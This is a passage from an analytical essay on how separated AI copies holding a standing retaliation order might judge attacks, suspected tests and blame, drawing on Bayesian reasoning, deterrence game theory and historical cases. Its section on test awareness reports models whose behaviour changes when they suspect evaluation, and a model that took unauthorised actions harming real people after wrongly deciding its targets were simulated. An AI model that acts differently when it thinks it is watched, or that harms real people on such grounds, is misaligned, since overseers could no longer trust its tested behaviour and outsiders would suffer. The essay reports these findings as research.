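Suppose one in five harmless silences comes from a regional power cut that also stops the time signal. If there has been no attack, the chance that B loses the second channel when it has lost the first is then about 22 percent instead of 2 percent. The second ratio falls from 40 to 3.7, and B's probability of an attack falls from 88 percent to 40 percent. Even if power cuts cause only one harmless silence in fifty, B's probability should be 79 percent. Joint failures may be so rare that B has never had one, in which case B is likely to infer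 from its logs that the channels are independent. A copy that has been through a power cut will know that the channels can fail together, so the two copies will disagree about how strongly a double failure points to an attack.

### How sure a copy has to be

A copy that has settled on a probability still needs to know whether it is high enough. Let *p* be the probability of an attack. Count the cost of leaving a real attack unanswered as 1 and the cost of retaliating when there was none as *k*, with no cost for a correct decision. Waiting then has an expected cost of *p*, and retaliating has an expected cost of *k*(1 − *p*). Retaliating is the better choice only if

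p > k / (1 + k).

The originator set *k* at 9, which gives the copies their threshold of 90 percent. Equivalently, the odds of an attack must be better than *k* to 1. A copy that starts with odds of 1 to 99 therefore needs evidence with a combined ratio above 891. B's combined ratio is 720, which falls narrowly short, so B holds back.

B would have retaliated if its prior had been 1.25 percent instead of 1 percent, and nobody can estimate the chance of an attack that precisely. The formula also assumes that B must decide now. If B can wait safely, one more piece of evidence with a ratio of only 1.24 would take it past the threshold for retaliating, and an honest all-clear would take it far below. Waiting hurts B only if its means of retaliation will decay or an enemy may find it.

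### The letters of last resort

Britain leaves a decision like B's to the commanders of its submarines, which carry all its nuclear weapons. In Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007), the physicist James Acton quotes the historian Peter Hennessy on how a commander is supposed to tell whether the country has been destroyed. The commander can listen to any broadcast but cannot radio home, because a transmission would give away the submarine's position. If no authenticated message comes from the prime minister or a deputy, he must judge from the absence of normal broadcasts. Hennessy reports that one of the very last tests is to check over several days whether BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, *Today*, is still on the air.

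A national radio station suits such a test because it almost never goes silent for days without a disaster, so a silence that long is strong evidence of one. It also doesn't share equipment with the navy's own links. But a power cut can silence it briefly. Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* repeats a report that submarines on patrol went on nuclear alert in 2004, when a power cut took Radio 4 off the air for 15 minutes. Forces News names no source, and the story fits badly with a test that takes days. Even if it is true, going on alert doesn't mean the crews concluded that Britain had been destroyed.

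This kind of test can also stop working. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) notes that the BBC had shut down Radio 4's long-wave broadcast a few weeks earlier. A crew that knew about the closure would learn nothing from silence on long wave. A copy that lost contact before anyone announced such a closure would hear a station that had never failed before go silent for good, and would treat that as strong evidence of an attack.

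On the blog Naval Gazing, one reader pointed out that a few well-aimed weapons could kill everyone entitled to give orders and leave most of the population alive. The blog's author replied that survivors would fill the airwaves with radio traffic, and that the commander would have a duty to find out who was in charge. Another reader added that an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can disable electronics, might silence every long-range transmitter in a country as small as Britain. The first reader also objected that most modern radio traffic does not carry far. So silence may be good evidence that something has happened to Britain but poor evidence that nobody is left to give orders, which is what the commander needs to know.

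If the commander concludes that Britain has been destroyed and no orders are coming, he opens a sealed letter from the prime minister. According to Naval Gazing, each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine, and officials destroy them unopened when the next prime minister takes office. A submarine already on patrol keeps the old letter. Tony Blair was reportedly annoyed in 1997 that one submarine would still be carrying instructions from his predecessor, John Major.

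All three accounts agree that the letters exist and agree on who writes them, but no government has revealed what is in them. The lists of options are hearsay. On Hennessy's list, which comes from an unnamed "veteran nuclear planner", the commander may be ordered to put himself under American command, head for Australia, strike the attacker's capital or use his own judgement. Naval Gazing and Forces News combine the first two options and add an order not to retaliate.

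Only James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, is clearly on record as saying he would have ordered the use of the weapons if it had become necessary. Forces News also reports that Major, Blair and Gordon Brown told the BBC their instructions ruled out nuclear attacks on civilian targets. Naval Gazing says Callaghan's is the only letter anyone has any insight into, so at least one of these accounts is wrong.

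The American system relies much less on how a crew interprets silence. According to Naval Gazing, many US nuclear weapons have coded locks that open only with a code from higher headquarters. If headquarters is gone, the lock stays shut unless someone has already passed on the code. Britain allows a crew to act without any message, and depends on its officers to judge correctly that none will come.

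The commander has to decide whether Britain has been destroyed before he opens the sealed letter and learns what the prime minister wants done. A copy, by contrast, has its standing instruction in context from the beginning, so whenever it tries to interpret a silence, it already knows which conclusion would oblige it to attack someone. If that knowledge affects how the copy reads ambiguous evidence, an originator could try encrypting the instruction, but the copy would then need a way to decrypt it without outside help.

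### What two officers saw from one submarine

Vasily Arkhipov and Valentin Savitsky disagreed about whether an attack was under way even though they were aboard the same submarine. Savitsky commanded the boat, B-59, one of four Soviet diesel submarines sailing to Cuba in October 1962, during the missile crisis. Arkhipov was the brigade's chief of staff. The National Security Archive (2012), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, says that each boat carried one nuclear torpedo and that the captains had oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the hull.

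The US Navy did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. On 24 October it issued a procedure for making submarines surface, in which ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals". The State Department passed this on to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the Soviet commanders later said in interviews that it never reached them. The explosions would have been strong evidence of a signal to a crew that had the notice, but much more like an attack to a crew that did not. John Peterson, an American officer who took part in the hunt, accepted in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different to the submarine crews.

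B-59 ran out of battery power and had to surface on the night of 27 October. By Arkhipov's account, which the National Security Archive (2022) published in English, aircraft passed 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, where officers direct a surfaced submarine. They shone searchlights, fired more than 300 cannon shells and dropped depth charges, while destroyers cut across the submarine's path and pointed their guns at it. When Savitsky came up, the glare and noise left him blinded and unable to understand what was happening.

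Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said in 2012 that Savitsky believed the war had started. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down. Nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo, and B-59 signalled to the Americans to stop their provocations.

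Accounts disagree on how close this came to a launch. Arkhipov was the only person from the conning tower to speak publicly about it. In his 1997 talk he used the word "nuclear" only when mentioning a newspaper headline, and he presented the emergency dive as something a commander *could* have ordered. He said that within a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the aircraft were firing past the boat, and he said nothing about his own part in calming Savitsky. Ketov and three members of B-59's crew said that Savitsky did order the dive and call for the torpedo, but none of the four witnessed the exchange on the tower.

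Each side had reasons to slant its account. Arkhipov saw the first press story, which drew on the account of Vadim Orlov, a radio intercept officer, as part of a campaign to defame the Soviet armed forces. The report that the commanders drafted in December 1962 left out the incident. Savitsky died before the 1997 conference, so all accounts of what he believed come from other people.

If Ketov's version is right, the two officers disagreed mainly because they saw different things. Savitsky had the searchlights in his eyes, while Arkhipov had a few more seconds to watch the tracer fire go past. After a short conversation they came to agree, as we would expect from the theorems on common priors and pooled evidence. If they had been on separate boats, each with its own torpedo, neither could have told the other what he saw.

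### When a copy suspects a test

Besides an attack or a fault, an AI copy has to consider whether it is being tested. Developers routinely test AI agents in staged situations, and a tester might stage a dead message link followed by signs of disaster. Recent models often consider this possibility. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, in 96 percent of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

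Suspecting that something is true can affect what a model does, even if the model doesn't believe it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined the model's internal activity during its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. It found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about which way the choices changed or by how much.

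Suppose B also considers that the evidence might come from a test, and gives a prior of 1 percent to an attack, 1 percent to a test and 98 percent to neither. Suppose too that a tester would make the loss of the two channels look just as it would after an attack. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the evidence gives 0.72 percent for an attack, 0.72 percent for a test and 0.098 percent for neither. B's probability of an attack is therefore 47 percent, compared with 88 percent when the calculation leaves out tests.

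More evidence of the same sort will never lift that figure above 50 percent. If a test imitates an attack perfectly, every new sign is equally likely under either, so the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change. A copy with a 90 percent threshold can therefore retaliate only if it initially thought a test less than one-ninth as likely as an attack. For B, that means a prior for a test below about 0.11 percent. An originator that often runs realistic drills makes its copies less likely to respond to a real attack. An attacker can exploit this by leaving clues that make a real attack look staged.

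Whether B retaliates also depends on how bad it thinks a mistake would be if the scene turned out to be a test. Suppose a third channel now fails, and this is ten times as probable after a real or staged attack as in an ordinary week. A copy that never considered tests would be about 99 percent sure of an attack and would retaliate. B is still just under 50 percent sure. If B thinks retaliating in a test is harmless, it can ignore the possibility of a test when deciding, so it retaliates too. If it thinks retaliating in a test is at least as bad as a real mistake, it holds back. Two copies with the same logs and the same probabilities can therefore disagree about retaliating only because they have different views of what a test is for.

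Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance on safety tasks. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure changed its performance substantially, improving it if the stated purpose was correct and worsening it if the purpose was wrong. Two copies that both took a staged attack for a test might therefore act differently, with one striking because it thought the test was of loyalty and the other holding back because it thought the test was of restraint.

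However, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a large effect from a single sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the sentence and 7 percent with it, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. The sentence also mentions what the benchmark measures, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

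Suspecting a test can also make a copy too willing to do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a 2026 AISI security exercise in which testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network and left it connected to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

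Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real", but the agent seems to have treated the programmers there as part of the exercise.

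A copy can't settle whether it is in a test by relying on what its operators told it. Anthropic found four other incidents in which testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In Claude's published constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic advises it to act as though the consequences may be real. For B, that means setting the test hypothesis aside when it decides, which brings it back to 88 percent and to holding back. If every copy follows this advice, it removes one source of disagreement between them.

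### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

B's prior of 1 percent for a test was a guess. Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* considers a case in which an agent knows that somebody has staged its situation for a duplicate. Dr. Evil is in a fortress on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The message says that the Force has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the fortress, and that the duplicate is having the same experiences, including reading this message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original.

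Dr. Evil remembers growing up as Dr. Evil, but so does his duplicate, so he cannot use that memory to work out which one he is. Elga compares him to a man locked in the boot of a car who knows that he will wake at one o'clock, forget it, and wake again at two. When the man wakes with no memory of an earlier waking, he should not conclude that it is one o'clock. A copy that an operator might restore from a saved state is in much the same position when it uses its memory to work out how long it has been running.

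Elga holds that an agent should assign equal probability to two predicaments if they belong to the same possible world and the agent cannot tell them apart from the inside. Predicaments in the same world differ only in who or when the agent is. He calls this general principle INDIFFERENCE.

His argument for an even split uses a man called Al. Researchers toss a coin that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads, and duplicate Al while he sleeps, whatever the result. In the morning Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

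1. The probability of heads is 10 percent, because waking up has told him nothing about the coin.
2. If he learned that he was Al, it would still be 10 percent, because the duplication happens either way.
3. If he learned only that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al, *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it would again be 10 percent.

Let *a* be the probability that he is Al. The first two claims give "heads and Al" a probability of 0.1*a* and "tails and duplicate" a probability of 0.9(1 − *a*). The third claim requires the first of these to be a tenth of their sum, so *a* must be 1/2.

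The argument depends on the third claim, which Elga defends with another story. In it, the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails, and keep the other in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that the third claim's condition holds. But someone with Al's memories would wake however the coin landed, so waking with them is no evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads should stay at 10 percent.

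Someone who rejects an even split can resist this argument. If Al were 90 percent sure that he was Al, learning the either-or fact would take his probability of heads to 50 percent, since 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. He could stand by that figure and deny that the coma case is a guide to the original one. *Against Self-Location* (2024) also rejects the link between the two cases, arguing that the coma case only looks like a question about which person one is. It allows that an even split may be the natural way for people to reason, but warns against drawing serious scientific conclusions from it.

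Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that INDIFFERENCE treats uncertainty as risk. A person who bets on a fair die faces a risk, because the chances are known. No chance process decided whether Dr. Evil would be the original, so there may be no specific probability he should assign. Weatherson also shows that with infinitely many duplicates, INDIFFERENCE gives each a probability of zero, although the probabilities should add up to one. This second objection does not apply to an originator with finitely many copies. *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) nevertheless accepts both INDIFFERENCE and the conclusion about Dr. Evil.

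Elga limits his INDIFFERENCE principle to duplicates that exist, which may be the most useful part of his paper for separated copies. He calls it absurd to give equal weight to every situation that would feel the same, because everyone would then have to assign a 50% chance to being a brain in a vat. A copy that only wonders whether its whole situation is a test can therefore consider this improbable, and should judge from what it knows of the originator's habits. But if it learns that the originator is currently running nine staged duplicates of it, all in the same state as itself, then under INDIFFERENCE it should assign a one-in-ten chance to being the copy in the field.

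How that affects B's belief in an attack depends on where the duplicates get their data. If the originator relays to them whatever the real post receives, the lost channels are as informative for a duplicate as for the original, so B can stay at 88 percent and doubt only whether its own weapons are real. If the data come from a script, B has at most one chance in ten of being the copy whose evidence is connected to the coordinator.

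An enemy that had stolen a copy's weights and memory could make the Force's threat in real life, by announcing that it was running duplicates and would mistreat any that retaliated. The threat would be weaker than in Elga's story for two reasons. A separated copy would have only the enemy's word that the message was true, whereas Dr. Evil knows that it is. Dr. Evil also surrenders to avoid the risk of torture, and a copy that gave no weight to its own treatment would not have that reason to stand down.

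## How can they disagree about who attacked?

Two copies can both be certain that an attack destroyed the coordinator and still blame different parties. Suppose A and B are both certain of the attack and believe that only X or Y could have done it. At separation the originator thought X was three times as likely as Y to attack, so both copies start with odds of 3 to 1 on X, a probability of 75 percent. The standing instruction's 90 percent threshold also applies to blame, so a copy may punish a party only if it is more than 90 percent sure that party is guilty.

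Each copy then finds one clue. A recovers a fragment of the attackers' software, and its style is six times as probable if Y attacked as it is if X did. B's instruments recorded the direction of the attack, which is four times as probable if X attacked as it is if Y did.

| Evidence | Odds, X to Y | Likelier attacker | Party punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's clue alone | 3 to 6 | Y, 67% | None |
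| B's clue alone | 12 to 1 | X, 92% | X |
| Both clues | 12 to 6 | X, 67% | None |

B reasons correctly from what it has, and punishes X. Yet the two clues together leave one chance in three that X is innocent, and copies that had pooled them would have punished no one. (The pooled odds assume that the two clues are independent.)

If A's clue had favoured Y by 30 to 1, A would have put the probability that Y attacked at 91 percent and punished Y, while B punished X. If there was only one attacker, at least one copy would have punished an innocent party. The pooled odds would have been 30 to 12 in favour of Y, or 71 percent, so the copies would again have held back if they had decided together.

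The threshold is the same for both suspects, but reaching it takes stronger evidence for Y than for X. A clue that favours X by more than 3 to 1 takes X past 90 percent, whereas a clue must favour Y by more than 27 to 1 to do the same for Y. Much therefore depends on whether the prior odds are still right.

### Knowledge that goes stale

Identifying an attacker depends more on what a copy knew at separation than detecting an attack does. A copy can count how often its links fail and listen for other stations. It can learn far less from its instruments about who has become an enemy of the originator, who has changed sides and who has acquired which weapons.

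The direction of the attack, for example, favours X by 4 to 1 only because X had more launch sites on that side when the copies separated. If Y has since built as many there, the direction favours neither and B should return to 75 percent, but B's recording would not show that Y had built them.

An out-of-date list misleads every copy in the same way, so it causes shared errors. Copies disagree when news reaches only some of them. Suppose that A, before its last link failed, heard that X had signed an alliance with the originator, which makes X 20 times less likely to have attacked. Combined with its original 6 to 1 clue, this makes A 98 percent sure that Y attacked, so A punishes Y. B has not heard the news and punishes X. This time the pooled evidence supports A, with a 91 percent probability that Y attacked, and B has probably attacked a new ally.

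The real attacker may also be missing from a copy's list of suspects. If a copy gives a party zero probability of guilt, no evidence can raise it. Suppose B had instead started with a probability of 60 percent for X, 20 percent for Y and 20 percent for an unknown party. If X would attack from the recorded direction 80 percent of the time, Y 20 percent and an unknown party 50 percent, B's probability for X after seeing the direction would be 77 percent, well below the threshold.

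*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes a case in which the wrong attacker was blamed. In 1998 the US Department of Defense discovered intruders in its computer networks while the country was preparing for possible military action in Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the attackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

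Background knowledge can also change how an AI system reads the same technical traces. Adamov and Carlsson (2025), in *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, used ChatGPT to analyse a cyberattack on Ukrainian government bodies in January 2022. Some traces matched Sandworm, a group within Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. Others pointed to Ember Bear, which belongs to a different GRU unit, especially when the model had extra training or additional intelligence. A copy could ignore this difference if its orders were to punish the state responsible, but not if they were to punish the unit.

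### Why better detection can weaken deterrence

The prior odds can also change because suspects respond to the way a defender assigns blame. Baliga and colleagues study this in a game with one defender and several possible attackers. Chance gives at most one of them an opportunity to attack, and that party decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which represents everything the defender knows about the event, such as the target, the servers involved and the style of the code. The signal is noisy, so it can indicate an attack when there was none, miss a real one, or point to the wrong party. The defender then decides whom to punish, if anyone.

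Let *p* be the probability that a suspect attacks when it has the chance, and *π* the probability that its attack would produce the signal the defender saw. If an attack is certain and each suspect was equally likely to get the chance, the odds of X's guilt against Y's are

(p<sub>X</sub> / p<sub>Y</sub>) × (π<sub>X</sub> / π<sub>Y</sub>).

This is Bayes' rule again. The first fraction is the prior odds, 3 to 1 in the example above, and the second is the likelihood ratio of the clue. The defender gains *y* by punishing a guilty suspect and loses 1 − *y* by punishing an innocent one, so it punishes a suspect only if the probability it assigns to that suspect's guilt exceeds 1 − *y*. The originator's 90 percent threshold corresponds to a *y* of 0.1.

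An attacker compares what it would gain with how much an attack would raise its chance of punishment. In equilibrium, each attacker does the best it can given how the defender responds, and the defender's beliefs match how often each party attacks. Baliga and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium, and that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before. The defender now suspects the aggressive party more and everyone else less, so the others are less likely to be punished if they attack.

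In the main example, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran punishes a suspect only if it is more than 75 percent sure that the suspect attacked. The table gives the probability of each signal after an attack, first with Iran's original detectors and then with better ones that never miss an Israeli attack.

| Attack | No sign | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
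| Saudi, either case | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Israeli, original detectors | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israeli, better detectors | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With the original detectors, Israel attacks on 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia on 50 percent. Signal 1 makes Iran 76 percent sure that Israel attacked, which is just enough for Iran to punish it. Signal 2 can only mean that Saudi Arabia attacked. Both countries therefore risk punishment, and each attacks only when its gain is high.

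The better detectors catch every Israeli attack, but a third of those attacks now produce signal 2. Iran can no longer be sure that signal 2 means Saudi Arabia attacked, so it stops punishing anyone for it. Saudi Arabia, now safe from punishment, attacks at every opportunity. That makes it a more likely source of signal 1 too, so Iran's confidence that signal 1 means Israel attacked falls to 62 percent. Iran then stops punishing Israel as well, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

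Better detection strengthens deterrence if the newly detected attacks are no harder to attribute than those already detected. Baliga and colleagues prove that, when detection and identification are independent in this sense, detecting more attacks always makes every attacker attack less. Reducing false alarms also never weakens deterrence.

### From one defender to several copies

Each copy can use the model's rule for when to punish, since the rule depends only on that copy's own beliefs and what the originator stands to lose. If the originator gives its copies more sensitive instruments without better means of telling suspects apart, each copy may become less willing to punish anyone.

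The proof that there is only one equilibrium doesn't apply to separated copies. It is about one defender whose beliefs match how often each suspect attacks, while a separated copy's beliefs reflect how often they attacked before it lost contact. If Y turns aggressive after that, the defender in the model would allow for the change, but the copies will go on suspecting X, so Y can attack at little risk.

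With several copies, there are also more chances for one of them to be wrong. Aambø's *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models an alliance whose members each receive a separate signal and vote on whether to retaliate. Retaliating against the wrong adversary counts as a false retaliation. In one case, each of four members has a 75 percent chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 10 percent chance otherwise. If one vote is enough, as it is for copies that can each act alone, the formula gives a 99.6 percent chance of retaliating after a real attack and a 34 percent chance of a false retaliation. Requiring two votes lowers these figures to 95 and 5 percent.

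Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes across 14 sets of probabilities. Equal votes did best on average, a single decider did worst, and the best threshold for equal votes was usually two out of four.

These results assume that members make independent errors, but copies with the same weights may not. The model also has only one suspect, so it can't represent two copies punishing different parties. And copies that are out of contact can't vote. An originator could divide the means of punishment so that two copies had to act together, but unless the copies could communicate reliably, they would face the same problem as the two generals.

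### The 2018 Olympics hack

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, hackers took down the official website, the stadium wifi and the televisions in the main press centre, according to the news site Security Affairs. Research teams around the world studied the malware, which they called Olympic Destroyer. Within days, the security company Kaspersky says, different teams had attributed it to Russia, China and North Korea. They relied on different features of the program, each of which analysts had previously linked to hackers from one of those countries.

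Recorded Future, a company that studies cyber threats, blames part of the confusion on analysts requiring too little similarity between programs. Software can measure exactly how much code two programs share, but an expert must decide how much is enough to suggest a common author. If the threshold is low enough, analysts can tell a coherent story blaming any of the three countries for the same malware.

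Two later developments largely settled the matter. On 24 February the *Washington Post* reported that US officials held the GRU responsible and believed it had tried to make the attack look North Korean. On 8 March, according to Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018), Kaspersky presented evidence that the clues pointing to North Korea were planted. Cisco's security research group, Talos, concluded that nobody should rely on software evidence alone. A separated copy that had only the malware and had to decide in the first week could have blamed any of the three.

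Such disputes can last because investigators may be unable to share what they know. On 19 December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for a destructive hack of Sony Pictures, but said it could not disclose all of its sources and methods (Krebs on Security, 2014). Ten days later, Fortune (2014) reported that two security firms had other theories. Taia Global had analysed the hackers' language and thought they were more likely to be Russian, while Norse suspected that a Sony insider had helped. Norse briefed the FBI on its evidence (Lemos, 2014), but the firms could not examine the intelligence behind much of the FBI's case, which reportedly included surveillance of North Korean networks (Chatham House, 2015).

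### How well AI systems assign blame

AI systems vary widely in how accurately they identify attackers in tests. In *CyLens* (2025), GPT-4o named the right attacker 40 percent of the time, while a much smaller model with specialised training reached 84 percent. In *AURA* (2025), GPT-4o chose the right group from more than 150 in 63 percent of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the right country in 83 percent, and the right country was always among its first two guesses. Naming a country is easier than naming a group, so a copy can more easily follow a standing instruction that targets states than one that targets organisations.

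In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) scored ten models on two existing tests of attacker attribution under the same rules. GPT-5.4 was right 70 percent of the time on one test and 30 percent on the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 82 percent of the time on the first and 42 percent on the second. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

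Scores also depend on whether a test gives credit for naming a group related to the right one. On one of the two tests, this more lenient rule raised GPT-5.4's score from 74 to 86 percent. In one question, a model answered Transparent Tribe when the culprit was SideCopy, which was acceptable only under the lenient rule. A copy about to impose a penalty needs the strict rule, since a related group may have had nothing to do with the attack.

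*Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes decoy services that lead an attacking AI agent to reveal which language model it runs on. The best method picked the correct model from 15 candidates 90 to 92 percent of the time. But many parties can use the same model, so identifying it doesn't reveal who sent the agent.

*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) tests whether language models can tell that attacks on different agents come from the same attacker. A model could do well on a small set of records when it saw them all at once. The models did no better than chance on a much larger set, which they had to read in pieces. Separated copies are in a similar position if each holds one piece of the record, although the study did not test them.

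Forged clues also cause errors, and AI may make them easier to produce. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents imitate five state-linked hacking groups. Between 55 and 80 percent of the techniques the agents used in successful attacks matched techniques documented for the groups they were imitating.

These accuracy figures don't show whether a model that is 92 percent sure is right 92 percent of the time. A copy needs its confidence to be reliable in this way when it decides whether it has passed a threshold. A system can often name the right group and still be far too confident when it is wrong.

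### What to do when blame is uncertain

A copy that cannot identify the attacker with enough confidence can wait. The US did so after Titan Rain, a series of intrusions in the early 2000s in which hackers stole army helicopter specifications and flight-planning software. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, the US did not retaliate because it could not be sure who was responsible. Waiting does little harm if more evidence is on its way. In the X and Y example, hearing from A would stop B from punishing X. But a separated copy may never hear from anyone, and in the meantime its knowledge of the suspects gets older. Attackers who expect the copies to wait have less to fear, especially if they can make their attacks hard to trace.

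If each copy scaled the penalty to its confidence in its main suspect, both would act, but B would impose 92 percent of the full penalty on X and A would impose 67 percent on Y. Whether X or Y was guilty, the other would be heavily punished for an attack it didn't make.

A milder penalty can also weaken deterrence, because the copies may use it instead of the full one. The originator values the full penalty at 1 if it hits the guilty party and −9 if it hits an innocent one. If the copies also have a milder penalty, valued at 0.8 and −2, then at about 92 percent confidence B chooses the milder one, because it expects a net benefit of 0.58 from it and 0.23 from the full penalty. B would now have to be more than 97 percent sure to choose the full penalty, rather than 90 percent. Baliga and colleagues show that adding a weaker weapon can therefore encourage attacks, whereas in their model adding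 a stronger one never does. They suggest that a defender can gain by promising never to use the weaker weapon. But the milder penalty would do much less harm if B were mistaken, which matters to an originator that cares about innocent parties.

The strictest option is to punish only after excluding every suspect but one. This protects the innocent if the list of suspects is complete, but a copy with an old list could exclude all but one suspect and punish that one when the real attacker was never on the list. The rule can also fail to deter. In another example from Baliga and colleagues, the US learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. If the US punished only when it found the code, North Korea would face a one in four chance of punishment. It gains a third as much from an attack as it loses from punishment, so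 it would attack every time.

Even a defender willing to act on weaker evidence can be worse off for gaining access to such proof. Before the US knows about the code, North Korea attacks on a quarter of its opportunities. Afterwards, the US treats an apparent attack without the code as more likely to be a false alarm and punishes it less often, so North Korea attacks on a third.

None of these options is best for every kind of evidence, but an originator writes the standing instruction before any attack, so it can commit its copies to a different response for each kind of signal. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender able to commit like this always reduces attacks, though sometimes by punishing less. In one example with a single attacker, a defender that can't commit punishes half the time whether the signal is weak or strong. The best commitment is to ignore the weak signal and punish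 three times in four after the strong one. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), the same three researchers therefore recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it isn't. They warn in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* that punishing the usual suspects after every attack tempts other adversaries and risks hitting the wrong party.

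A high probability of guilt may not be enough for separated copies to treat an attack's origin as clear. B's 92 percent confidence comes from a clue of only 4 to 1 and prior odds that may be years old. An originator could also require that the clue itself favour one suspect by at least 20 to 1, so that old suspicions could not supply most of the confidence. B would then hold back. This rule would let some guilty parties escape, and it would not prevent every mistake. The copy with a 30 to 1 clue against Y would still act, although seeing B's evidence would have lowered its confidence to 71 percent.

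## How do copies' values change while they are apart?

Copies that blame different parties may still share the aim of punishing the guilty and sparing the innocent, but value drift can end that agreement. A change in behaviour alone does not show that a copy's values have changed. If B stops guarding a harbour because it learns that the harbour has silted up, the originator would probably have called off the guard too. If B stops because it no longer cares about the harbour, its values have changed. A reference copy that knew everything B had learned would stop guarding in the first case and continue in the second.

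The copies' choices alone may not reveal whether their values have changed. A copy retaliates when its prior odds of an attack times the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceed k, which measures how bad it considers a mistaken retaliation relative to failing to answer a real attack. Suppose A learns something that halves its prior odds. B comes to distrust its instruments, which halves the combined likelihood ratio of their readings. C comes to consider a mistaken retaliation twice as bad, which doubles k. From then on, all three make the same choice whenever they receive the same readings, although A has learned a fact, B shows inference drift and C shows value drift.

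A change in a copy's values is hard to tell from a change in its beliefs, because the copy doesn't store its values as numbers that someone could look up. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) discusses software copies of human brains, whose values might diverge as their experiences differ. In a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson takes Shulman to assume that a mind's values would fit in a small file. Hanson doubts that anyone could separate a large mind's values from the rest of it. Language models give his doubt some support, because the same weights determine what a model knows and what it favours, and the same context holds its orders, its sensor reports and its own notes. A model can read a note saying "X is dangerous" as a fact about X or as a reason to want X gone.

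A copy can fail without learning new facts or adopting new values. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes agents that act on an outdated version of a rule while the current version is in their context. A copy that did this would seem to have changed its aims when it had only lost track of them.

### What summaries leave out

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's context nears the limit, the software around it usually asks the model to summarise its work, discards the rest and continues from the summary. Engineers call this *compaction*. A copy that ran for a long time would go through compaction repeatedly, each time working from its own previous summary.

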